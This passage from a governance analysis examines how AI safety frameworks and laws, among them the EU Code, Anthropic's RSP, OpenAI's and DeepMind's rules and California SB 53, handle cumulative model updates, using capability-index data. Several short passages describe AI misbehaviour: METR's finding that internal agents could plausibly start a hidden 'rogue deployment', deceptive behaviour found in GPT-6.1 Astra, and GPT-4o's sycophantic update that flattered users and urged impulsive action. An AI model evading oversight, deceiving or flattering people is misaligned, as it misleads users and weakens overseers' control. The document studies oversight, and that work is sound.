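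METR acknowledged that its definition was circular. A conclusion that applies only to small improvements does not tell anyone how long it will remain valid, because somebody has to measure the next model to find out whether it is covered. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore made a forecast for the next six months:

1. It used past results to estimate a range of growth rates for OpenAI's models and a range of possible time horizons for the new one.
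2. It treated the new model as 60 days older than it was, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally before release.
3. It projected the results forward and took the 97.5th percentile as the worst case.

The worst case was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too low for a catastrophe through either of the two dangers. Going from the measured 2 hours 42 minutes to 20 hours takes a little under three doublings, or nearly a year at one doubling every four months, the faster of the two trends METR considered. But the measurement was uncertain. From the top of its range, 5 hours 50 minutes, reaching 20 hours would take about seven months, only slightly longer than the six-month forecast.

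The forecast also assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computation. METR had been making such projections for only about eight months. It relied on OpenAI's assurances, including one that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's abilities, without independently verifying them. METR did not assess misuse, biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems inside AI companies.

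Part of what it left out soon became important. In February and March 2026, still within the six months, METR assessed the risks from AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several companies' most capable internal models over a period of time, where the earlier reports had started from a single release. One of its main conclusions, given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. This shows that a margin for one danger may provide no margin for a closely related one, though it doesn't refute the earlier forecast, which was about models surviving independently in the outside world.

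### New versions that replace old ones

When a town allows an eighth factory, its smoke adds to the smoke from the other seven. When a developer replaces version 7 of a model with version 8, people stop using version 7. If r(k) is the risk from the k-th factory or model version, the total for the factories is

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(8),

but the total for the model is just r(8). Anyone who adds up the risks of every version ever released is counting risks that may no longer exist. Replacement also makes some mistakes reversible, because the developer can withdraw a bad update.

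This is a good answer to someone who treats each release as another source of pollution, but it does not answer the main objection to tiered review, which is that r(8) may itself be much higher than the risk at the last full review. Version 8 keeps most of the changes made in versions 1 to 7, even after those versions are gone.

Old versions can also remain available after an update. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and improve it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. OpenAI accepts that a company sharing weights should consider how a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. With closed models, developers keep older versions in service for businesses that have built products around them. An attacker can then choose whichever version is easiest to misuse. If version 8 refuses 98% of harmful requests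 but version 5 is still available and refuses only 86%, the safeguards in version 8 do little to stop someone who knows about version 5.

Growing use can also raise total risk even when each new version is safer than the one it replaces. If an update reduces the expected harm per user by a third but the number of users doubles, total expected harm rises by a third (2 × 2/3 = 4/3). The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU Code's safety chapter, recognises that risk can grow with a model's reach. For risk assessment, it generally defines a "model" to include all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the widely used ones. Anthropic's Risk Reports have also quantified risk across all its deployed models since February 2026.

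The replacement argument works best for a developer that keeps its weights private and retires each version when it releases the next, but even that developer has to consider how many users it has.

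## What current frameworks and laws require when a model is updated

None of the main frameworks clearly allows a company to compare each update only with the previous one and never repeat the full review. The EU's Code of Practice and Anthropic's policy both set a time limit of about six months, while OpenAI relies mainly on capability thresholds. But Google DeepMind's rule and California's law don't specify which earlier version an update should be compared with. In nearly every case, the company decides whether an update matters.

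### Who has to follow the EU Code

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. A company can show it meets these duties by signing and following the Code of Practice, which came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A company that hasn't signed still has to obey the Act, but must prove in some other way that it does.

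In a statement reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), the experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter's duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They also wanted the safety unit of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, to grow to 100 staff.

The Commission's enforcement powers are recent. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, ask for access to a model or order a recall until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. There has been little time for disputes over what counts as a minor update, so most of what follows relies on the Code's wording.

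### From light evaluations to full review

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) describes two levels of assessment. At the lower level (Measure 1.2), a company runs "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it chooses. It can define these points by time, training compute, inference compute (the computation a model uses to answer), stage of development, user access, or the tools and permissions the model has. These evaluations don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. The company must justify its trigger points in a written framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

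The choice of trigger points affects which changes a company notices. A company that tests after every 10% increase in training compute will examine most further training but may miss the effects of a new tool, while one that tests only when it adds tools may miss months of post-training. The Code lists possible trigger points but doesn't require any particular combination.

A company must carry out the full review before it first puts a model on the market. It must repeat the review whenever it has to update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 gives two reasons for an update, a material change and the passage of time.

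The first applies when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The examples include further post-training, additional tools, more inference compute, new uses, serious incidents, near misses, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. Changes in capability, behaviour or exposure can therefore lead to full review. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the review before releasing the changed version.

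Under this rule, the reference is a written argument about a reviewed model. Suppose the company in the earlier example argues in its report that the model's score of 40 is well below a danger level of 70. A single 3-point update barely weakens that argument, but twelve of them raise the score to 76 and invalidate it. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that the last update was small. In this respect, the rule works as an aggregate-change trigger.

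The Code also requires the company to list in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. A careful company could explicitly limit total change by writing "any version that scores 10 points more than this one", but a less careful one could write "a substantial increase in capability" without saying what the increase is measured from.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the duty applies only when the company has reasonable grounds. Those grounds will often come from the company's own light evaluations, so a change that the tests miss may never lead to a full review under this part of the rule. The Code partly accounts for this by requiring a safety margin, which the company must set after considering improvements made after the assessment, tests that understate a model's ability, and safeguards that people find ways around. The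 company's report must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ in capability and behaviour. A company that plans monthly updates must therefore consider all six when it writes the report.

### The six-month rule

The second reason for an update is the calendar. If a model is among a company's most capable on the market, the company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on another full review. There are three exemptions:

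1. The model's capabilities, behaviour and affordances (its tools, permissions and similar conditions) have not changed since the last report.
2. The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
3. The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model for every risk the company has identified.

The first exemption is narrow because Samwald and colleagues left out the word "materially", which they used in the rule on changes. A company that has released even one small improvement to the model's capabilities can't honestly claim that nothing has changed, so a series of minor updates should make the six-month duty apply even if none of them triggered a review earlier.

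The second exemption saves a company from writing a long report on a model that it is about to replace. This makes sense if the replacement gets a full review before release. The justification would be much weaker if "a more capable model" could mean a slightly better version of the same model, because a company with monthly updates might then always have a more capable one less than a month away. The Code's glossary doesn't rule out this reading, because it defines "model" as a single version when models are compared. However, a company would have trouble reconciling this use of the exemption with the Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

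The six-month rule covers only a company's most capable models. Once the company has several stronger models on the market, an older one may be subject only to the rule on material change. A popular older model could then gain new tools and millions of users without a scheduled review, as long as the company doesn't consider its justification materially undermined.

Even when the rule applies, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risks.

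### Safe reference models

The third exemption is the part of the Code that comes closest to the objection. A company can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions, set out in Appendix 2.2:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
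- The company knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

If all three conditions hold for a risk, the company doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give outside researchers free access to study it afterwards. If they hold for every risk, the company is also exempt from the six-month update. It still has to assess the model itself and send the AI Office a report that includes why the model qualifies. The exemption therefore lets a company skip the most independent part of full review based on tests that resemble a light check.

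Under the Code, a "safe reference model" must either have been on the market before July 2025 or have completed the full review, with acceptable risks and a report that the AI Office has received. The company must also know the model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Passing a light check does not by itself qualify an earlier version as the reference.

Models from before July 2025 are an exception, since they may never have had the kind of review the Code requires. The exception matters less over time, because a new model qualifies for lighter treatment only if it is about as weak as the old one. The drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A company could use one of these to justify lighter treatment of a small, cheap model, but not of a far more capable one.

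Under the condition on benchmark scores, a company may also disregard "minor increases in capabilities" over the reference model if they don't materially increase the risk. Whether several minor increases count together depends on whether the reference model stays the same.

Suppose model A scores 50 and completes a full review with outside evaluators. The company then releases versions B, C and D, which score 52, 54 and 56. If it compares each version with A, the increases are 2, 4 and 6 points, and eventually it can no longer call the increase minor. But if it may compare C with B and D with C, each increase is only 2 points. The Code has no separate rule that adds up increases a company has already disregarded.

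The Code is unclear on whether B can become a reference. The company has identified and analysed B's risks, judged them acceptable and submitted a report, so it could argue that B has completed the full review. It left out only outside evaluation, which the Code allowed it to do. On this reading, a company could build a chain of versions in which only the first had outside evaluators.

The stricter reading has better support. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete all the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full review. This wording implies that a model exempted from outside evaluation has not had the full review. The Code also requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors in these comparisons, which leaves less room for repeated small increases. The AI Office could settle the question by stating in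 its guidance that a model exempted from outside evaluation can't become a reference model.

### When an update becomes a new model

A company must do a full review before putting a model on the market, so it matters whether an updated model counts as a new one. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later development by the same company, before or after release, is part of the same model. A company that fine-tunes a model every month for a year therefore still has one model, and when it needs another full review depends on the rules on material change and the six-month limit.

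This helps catch accumulated change because the company's duties continue after release, so it can't treat the review as finished. But a long series of post-training rounds could transform the model without it ever counting as a new model. A company that started again with pre-training would need a full review before release, even if the result were only slightly better.

The guidelines treat changes by other companies differently. A business that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. This rule determines who is responsible, and doesn't set a level at which the original developer must review its own updates. Small changes could also escape it. If three businesses in turn each add a fifth of the original computation, and the Commission judges each of them separately, none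 passes a third, although together they have added three-fifths. Computation is also a poor measure of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, which was effective but used little computation.

### Anthropic's move from total change to the calendar

Anthropic's policy once had the clearest limit of any company framework on how much a model could change in total before it was tested again. The first version, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also required them every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools that effective compute might not reflect.

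The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force from October of that year, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. It kept the previous version's compute limit but lengthened the time limit.

Small increases in effective compute compound quickly across updates. If each update raises effective compute by 40%, four updates bring it to about 3.8 times its original level (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4). A fifth update of the same size brings it to about 5.4 times and triggers the assessment.

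Anthropic dropped this arrangement when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has no fixed limit on effective compute and instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models used only inside Anthropic if they pose significantly greater risks of misaligned behaviour or automated research than the models in an earlier report.

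A Risk Report covers more than capability tests. Anthropic has to assess each model's abilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also report noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report, and it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Carrying out these duties could reveal bio-creep in the safeguards.

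The Risk Report provides a check on accumulated change, but only on a schedule. An update released the day after one report's coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months, because the first report comes out 30 days after that date and the next comes out six months later.

Anthropic has a separate rule for large advances between reports. It must publish an analysis of a newly released model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than all those models. The company refined this rule in version 3.3, in May 2026.

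Here the reference version can move, because the earlier public analysis may be either a Risk Report or a system card, the document of test results that Anthropic publishes with a new model. Suppose a Risk Report covers a model that scores 40 on some measure of ability, and Anthropic regards 10 points as a significant increase. Anthropic then releases three models that score 46, 52 and 58, each with a system card that analyses the relevant risks. Each model scores 6 points above the last. In this example the off-cycle rule works as a previous-version trigger, so none of the three triggers an off-cycle analysis, even though the third scores 18 points above the model in the Risk Report.

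How much this matters depends on how thorough the system cards are. They can contain extensive tests, and a thorough card may cover most of what a full review would. But Anthropic describes its Risk Reports as held to a higher standard of thoroughness and coverage than its system cards. The off-cycle rule lets a system card move the reference point forward despite this lower standard, and the next Risk Report has to cover anything the card missed.

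Anthropic's 2024 policy also committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. Under the new policy, version 3.4, a model can be released before the Risk Report that covers it. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, though it remains free to pause in others. However, Anthropic has signed the EU Code, which requires it to complete a review before releasing a material change to a model on the European market.

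Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

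Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Roughly once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, regards the new reports as valuable for transparency, but its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

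### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as agents that substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the earlier reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards no longer reasonably apply. It covers an incremental update if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability.

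The word "unexpectedly" could exclude increases that accumulate gradually. If OpenAI expects each monthly update to add 3 points, and each does, the total increase over the year is not unexpected. The rule also doesn't specify which version staff should measure the increase from. Asking whether earlier reports still apply is closer to an aggregate-change trigger because it covers changes since the last assessment, but those changes are in how people use the model.

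OpenAI's main protection is the capability threshold. Staff run automated tests, and a result that suggests a model may have reached the High or Critical level can lead to a deeper investigation. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

This wording may not last, given the rewrite that Constantin reported. OpenAI's November post describes safety reviews before internal use and before outside release. These should catch a large increase in access, but they are less suited to a model that is already on sale and improves a little every month, unless OpenAI treats each new version as another release.

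Google DeepMind assesses the risks of a frontier model before its first outside release. It assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new capabilities or the "material increase in performance" that METR quoted. That wording doesn't specify which earlier version is the baseline, so the rule could be triggered by the total change across several updates or only by the change since the previous version.

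Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a second check and can catch a slow rise whichever version staff use for comparison. The company makes the first judgement about both the performance increase and the threshold, but it is also subject to the EU Code because Google signed it.

### State law in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't prescribe a set of tests, so even a large developer's report may describe less than a full review.

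SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. One company could count all changes since its last transparency report, while another could look at each update separately. Both could comply if they described their methods and followed them. If the published description is specific enough, outsiders can see which earlier version a company compares its updates with.

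The law adds up changes only to determine whether a model is covered. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. A model that begins with 8 × 10^25 operations and receives another 3 × 10^25 in later rounds therefore exceeds the threshold. Once a model is covered, no amount of further training automatically counts as a substantial modification.

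Large developers must also review their frameworks once a year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Neither duty requires a fresh assessment of every released model, and SB 53 does not require outside audits. New York has since amended its RAISE Act to closely follow California's approach.

### The rules compared

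The table sorts these rules by the four kinds of trigger. "Possible" means a company could read the text that way, but the text doesn't clearly require it.

| Rule | Previous version | Aggregate change | Capability threshold | Calendar | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, full review | No | Yes, in effect: the company's last justification must still hold | Risk tiers, with a safety margin, help decide whether risks are acceptable | Six months for the most capable models, with three exemptions | The company, under AI Office supervision |
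| EU Code, exemption from outside evaluation | Possible, if an exempted version can become the reference | Yes, if the safe reference model stays the same | No | No | The company, which must justify the exemption to the AI Office |
| Anthropic, 2023 | No | Fourfold effective compute | Determines the safeguards required | Three months | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | No | Fourfold effective compute since the last comprehensive assessment | Determines the safeguards required | Six months of accumulated post-training | Anthropic |
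| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Possible for off-cycle analyses, because system cards can move the reference | No fixed limit | Can make outside review compulsory | Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | Possible, for "unexpectedly" large gains | In part, if earlier reports no longer apply | Main trigger | No fixed interval | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
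| Google DeepMind | Possible | Possible | Alert thresholds | No fixed interval | Google DeepMind |
| California SB 53 (transparency report) | Possible | Possible | Set by the developer | None for released models | The developer, by a method it publishes |

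## How far models move between full reviews

The wording of these rules matters most if models change a lot between full reviews. Outsiders can't measure that directly because companies don't always say which assessments were full reviews, but public test scores show how much models change between releases. At OpenAI, a series of small steps over less than nine months added up to about two-thirds of the gap in scores between GPT-4 and o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering.

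### Eight small steps at OpenAI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table lists each OpenAI model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro that scored higher than all the company's earlier models, with gains calculated before rounding.

| Model | Release date | Index | Gain over previous row | Epoch's range |
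|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 147.3 to 156.3 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 0.5 | 147.4 to 157.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.8 | 3.3 | 151.2 to 160.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 1.0 | 152.2 to 161.4 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 1.1 | 153.8 to 164.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.2 | 0.4 | 153.7 to 163.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 1.7 | 155.4 to 165.5 |
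| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.6 | 0.7 | 156.4 to 165.9 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | 2.7 | 158.4 to 170.3 |

The total gain over the eight steps is 11.3 points, but no single step exceeds 3.3, so none would have triggered a rule requiring full review after a 4-point gain over the previous version. For comparison, Epoch AI scores GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2 and o1, from December 2024, at 142.7, a gain of 16.5 points in 21 months.

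The size of the largest step depends on how releases are grouped. The eight later models came out on only five dates. If OpenAI had treated everything released on one day as a single update, the December release would have gained 4.2 points over GPT-5 Pro, enough to set off the same 4-point trigger.

The total also mixes gains from newer models with gains from the extra computation that Pro models use for each answer. The standard models gained 8.6 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and the Pro models gained 10.8 from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. Every step in the table is a gain because the table includes only models that set a record. It omits GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which scored 149.8, slightly below GPT-5.

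Some of the eight models may have been reviewed before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes testing of GPT-5.5 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), though AISI could not verify that the final version of the safeguards worked. Anthropic also gets outside testing for some of its smaller releases. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, AISI, METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. The 11.3 points are therefore an upper limit on the unreviewed change over this period, which assumes that none of the later releases had a full review. The true figure may be much smaller.

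### What the index can and can't measure

For each test, Epoch fits a curve that relates a model's capability to its expected score. In simplified form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch estimates all these values together. A test counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard tests. This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them.

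The index uses an arbitrary scale, on which Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores a model only if it has at least four test results. Old scores can shift because Epoch AI updates the whole index as new results arrive. In a later edition, the total gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro was 11.7 points instead of 11.3, and the largest step was 3.0 instead of 3.3.

Epoch's ranges for neighbouring models overlap heavily, so the size of any one step is very uncertain. But the range for GPT-5 ends at 156.3, and the range for GPT-5.5 Pro starts higher, at 158.4. The data are therefore much stronger evidence that OpenAI's models improved a lot over the period than for any claim about a particular update.

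Tests also become less informative as models approach full marks. On the curve above, the slope at a score of p is s × p × (1 − p), which is 0.25s at 50% and about 0.05s at 95%. The same error in the score therefore produces roughly five times as much error in estimated capability at 95% as at 50%. The index partly avoids this problem by adding harder tests, but a developer that keeps using an old test still has it.

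More importantly, the index measures general ability rather than danger. Epoch compares it to an IQ test. A model that is very good at one dangerous task and mediocre at everything else could score low. A company can also train its models to do well on popular tests, making them look more capable than they are. Even if every point on the index represents the same gain in ability, the increase in danger may vary. A gain of 3 points might make no difference to an attacker, or it might turn a failed attack into a successful one.

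Epoch AI finds that the best score across all companies has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a model at the frontier would gain about 7 points between reviews six months apart. The average does not show large changes in particular skills. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on a programming test and from 27.6% to 64.9% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic says it had never explicitly trained the model for some of the robot tasks.

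### Longer tasks and harder hacking

When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, a gain of 11.3 points would be about 2.3 doublings, which would raise GPT-5's horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 11 hours. METR's faster trend, with the horizon doubling every four months, gives about 10 hours over the same period.

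The agreement between these projections is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures depend on how models do on tests. A change that made models better at tests in particular would raise both. Epoch AI estimates that growth in its index became 90% faster in April 2024 and that growth in the time horizon became 40% faster that October. The rise of reasoning models and of reinforcement learning could explain both increases, but a shared flaw in the tests could also contribute. A single model's time horizon is also hard to estimate precisely, as METR's wide range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max showed.

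AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes large gains in government tests of hacking and software skills. In 2023, the best models could do cybersecurity tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year of experience. In 2025, they began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. AISI tracks the best model so far from any company, so these results don't show how much one company's model changed between reviews. They also don't show that models can complete expert tasks reliably.

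In at least one case, cyber ability jumped. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a separate index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was a major advance at developing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of software flaws. It was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. A rule that triggers a review when a model scores well above the previous version on a good cyber test would probably have caught a jump like Mythos Preview's. Small steps are therefore only part of the problem in cybersecurity, and perhaps not the largest part.

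The available tests limit how well this movement can be measured. Most tests in Epoch's cyber index measure how well a model exploits a flaw, and few cleanly measure whether it can find one. The tests are also becoming too easy for the best models. Once a model gets nearly everything right, further progress hardly changes its score. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released a harder set of tests in June, with tasks such as breaking into a restricted network.

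### Gains from post-training

The estimates by Davidson and colleagues date from 2023, but Epoch's index allows a rougher check on newer models. Companies that update a model under the same name have often kept the pre-trained base and changed only the post-training, although they don't always disclose this.

Some of these updates brought large gains. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 4.3 points between June and October 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.0 between December 2024 and March 2025. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, 4 points is about three and a half months of progress. Other updates changed scores less. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points over two updates in six months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 1.6 points between March and May 2025, but by June it was 1.2 points above its March score. All these differences are uncertain, and some of the smaller ones may be noise.

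DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer case, because DeepSeek built it by further training the pre-trained base of V3, mainly with reinforcement learning. R1 came out less than four weeks after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, twice the largest step in the OpenAI table. Part of that gain came from the extra computation R1 uses to write out long chains of reasoning for each answer, rather than from better weights.

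In a more recent example, also from DeepSeek, the company released two models in April 2026, V4-Pro and the smaller V4 Flash. An updated V4 Flash in July scored 154.4 on Epoch's index, 5.1 points above the April version of V4-Pro, and Epoch's ranges for the two don't overlap. The index has no score for the first V4 Flash. If that version was weaker than V4-Pro, as smaller models usually are, the update gained more than 5 points in about three months. A reviewer going by the update's name might have expected a minor revision.

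### Gains without new weights

Scaffolding can change results even more, at least on some tests. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules a model has to work out for itself. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the model scored 62.7% on these puzzles with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and solved nearly everything with a custom adapter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher score as 99.9%.

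The gap of 37 points comes entirely from the software around the model. The adapter used OpenAI's own tools for managing what stays in the model's context during a task, which probably matters a lot in puzzles that take many moves. On a test of short factual questions, the same adapter might add very little. The result shows that a score can be far below what the same weights can achieve, though it doesn't mean that scaffolding generally adds 37 points. A developer could test a model with plain scaffolding during a full review, improve the scaffolding six months later, and release a much more capable system without further training.

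Extra computation at the time of use has a similar effect. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra at five levels of effort on its own index, which covers knowledge work, programming and science:

| Effort | Score |
|---|---|
| Low | 43 |
| Medium | 52 |
| High | 55 |
| Extra high | 55 |
| Maximum | 57 |

Most of the 14-point difference comes from raising effort from low to medium, and further increases add little. A review at maximum effort should therefore cover the lower settings fairly well, at least for the kinds of task in this index, but a review at low effort would miss a lot. Epoch's index doesn't capture this difference because Epoch gives each model one score for all its effort settings. Only the Pro models have separate scores. Pro's lead over the standard model on Epoch's index grew from 0.5 points for GPT-5 to 2.7 points for GPT-5.5, but the uncertainty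 is large enough that this may not be a real trend.

The higher settings become easier to use as models get faster and cheaper. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at 75 minutes. An attacker with a fixed amount of time could therefore make nearly twice as many attempts. A scaffold that runs a model a hundred times and keeps the best result may be too expensive for most people at the time of a full review but affordable a year later.

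These sources of improvement also interact, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed to the 11.3 points. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to make better use of long reasoning, and better scaffolding helps only if the model can use the tools it provides. A company could find out by testing an old model with new scaffolding and a new model with old scaffolding. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't have the company's internal versions.

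### Whether measured risk rose too

The Chinese organisation Concordia AI launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to measure both the abilities and the safeguards of AI models, since risk depends on both. The platform covers models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

In each area, Concordia gives a model two scores. The capability score comes from tests of potentially dangerous skills, such as solving hacking exercises or finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. The safety score comes from tests of the model's behavior, including whether it refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for models that are capable and poorly protected. A model can therefore become more capable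 without its risk index rising if its safeguards improve enough.

Over the year to autumn 2025, the highest risk index recorded for any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. These figures overstate the general trend because this maximum can't go down, and one capable model with weak safeguards can raise it even if every other model has become safer.

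The risk indices for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models stayed low in all four areas, even as the models became more capable. The indices for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then fell in three of the areas. The loss-of-control index for xAI's Grok models rose sharply. Reasoning models were much more capable than other models but only about as safe, so their developers had not, on average, improved safeguards to match.

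For OpenAI, the best available measure doesn't show risk rising along with ability during that year. But the data stop in autumn 2025, before most of the releases in the table. The safety tests also use known jailbreaks, and a skilled attacker can invent new ones. Nor do the tests measure how many people use a model or what tools they give it.

OpenAI's own ratings, which are more recent, suggest the opposite. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, looks like a modest update to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports gains of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work. Yet according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), it is the first model OpenAI has publicly released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The company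 responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. A developer that considered only the gain over GPT-6 Astra, without checking the model against a fixed threshold, could have called the update minor.

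## Whether light checks notice accumulated change

Routine checks can catch a harmful update only if they include a test for the particular fault and someone acts on the result. OpenAI's checks did not stop a sharp rise in flattery in GPT-4o in April 2025, while its tests caught deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Each fault became apparent in a single update, so neither case is direct evidence of whether staff would notice the same decline spread over a year.

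### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million users a week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The update that finished rolling out on 25 April made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

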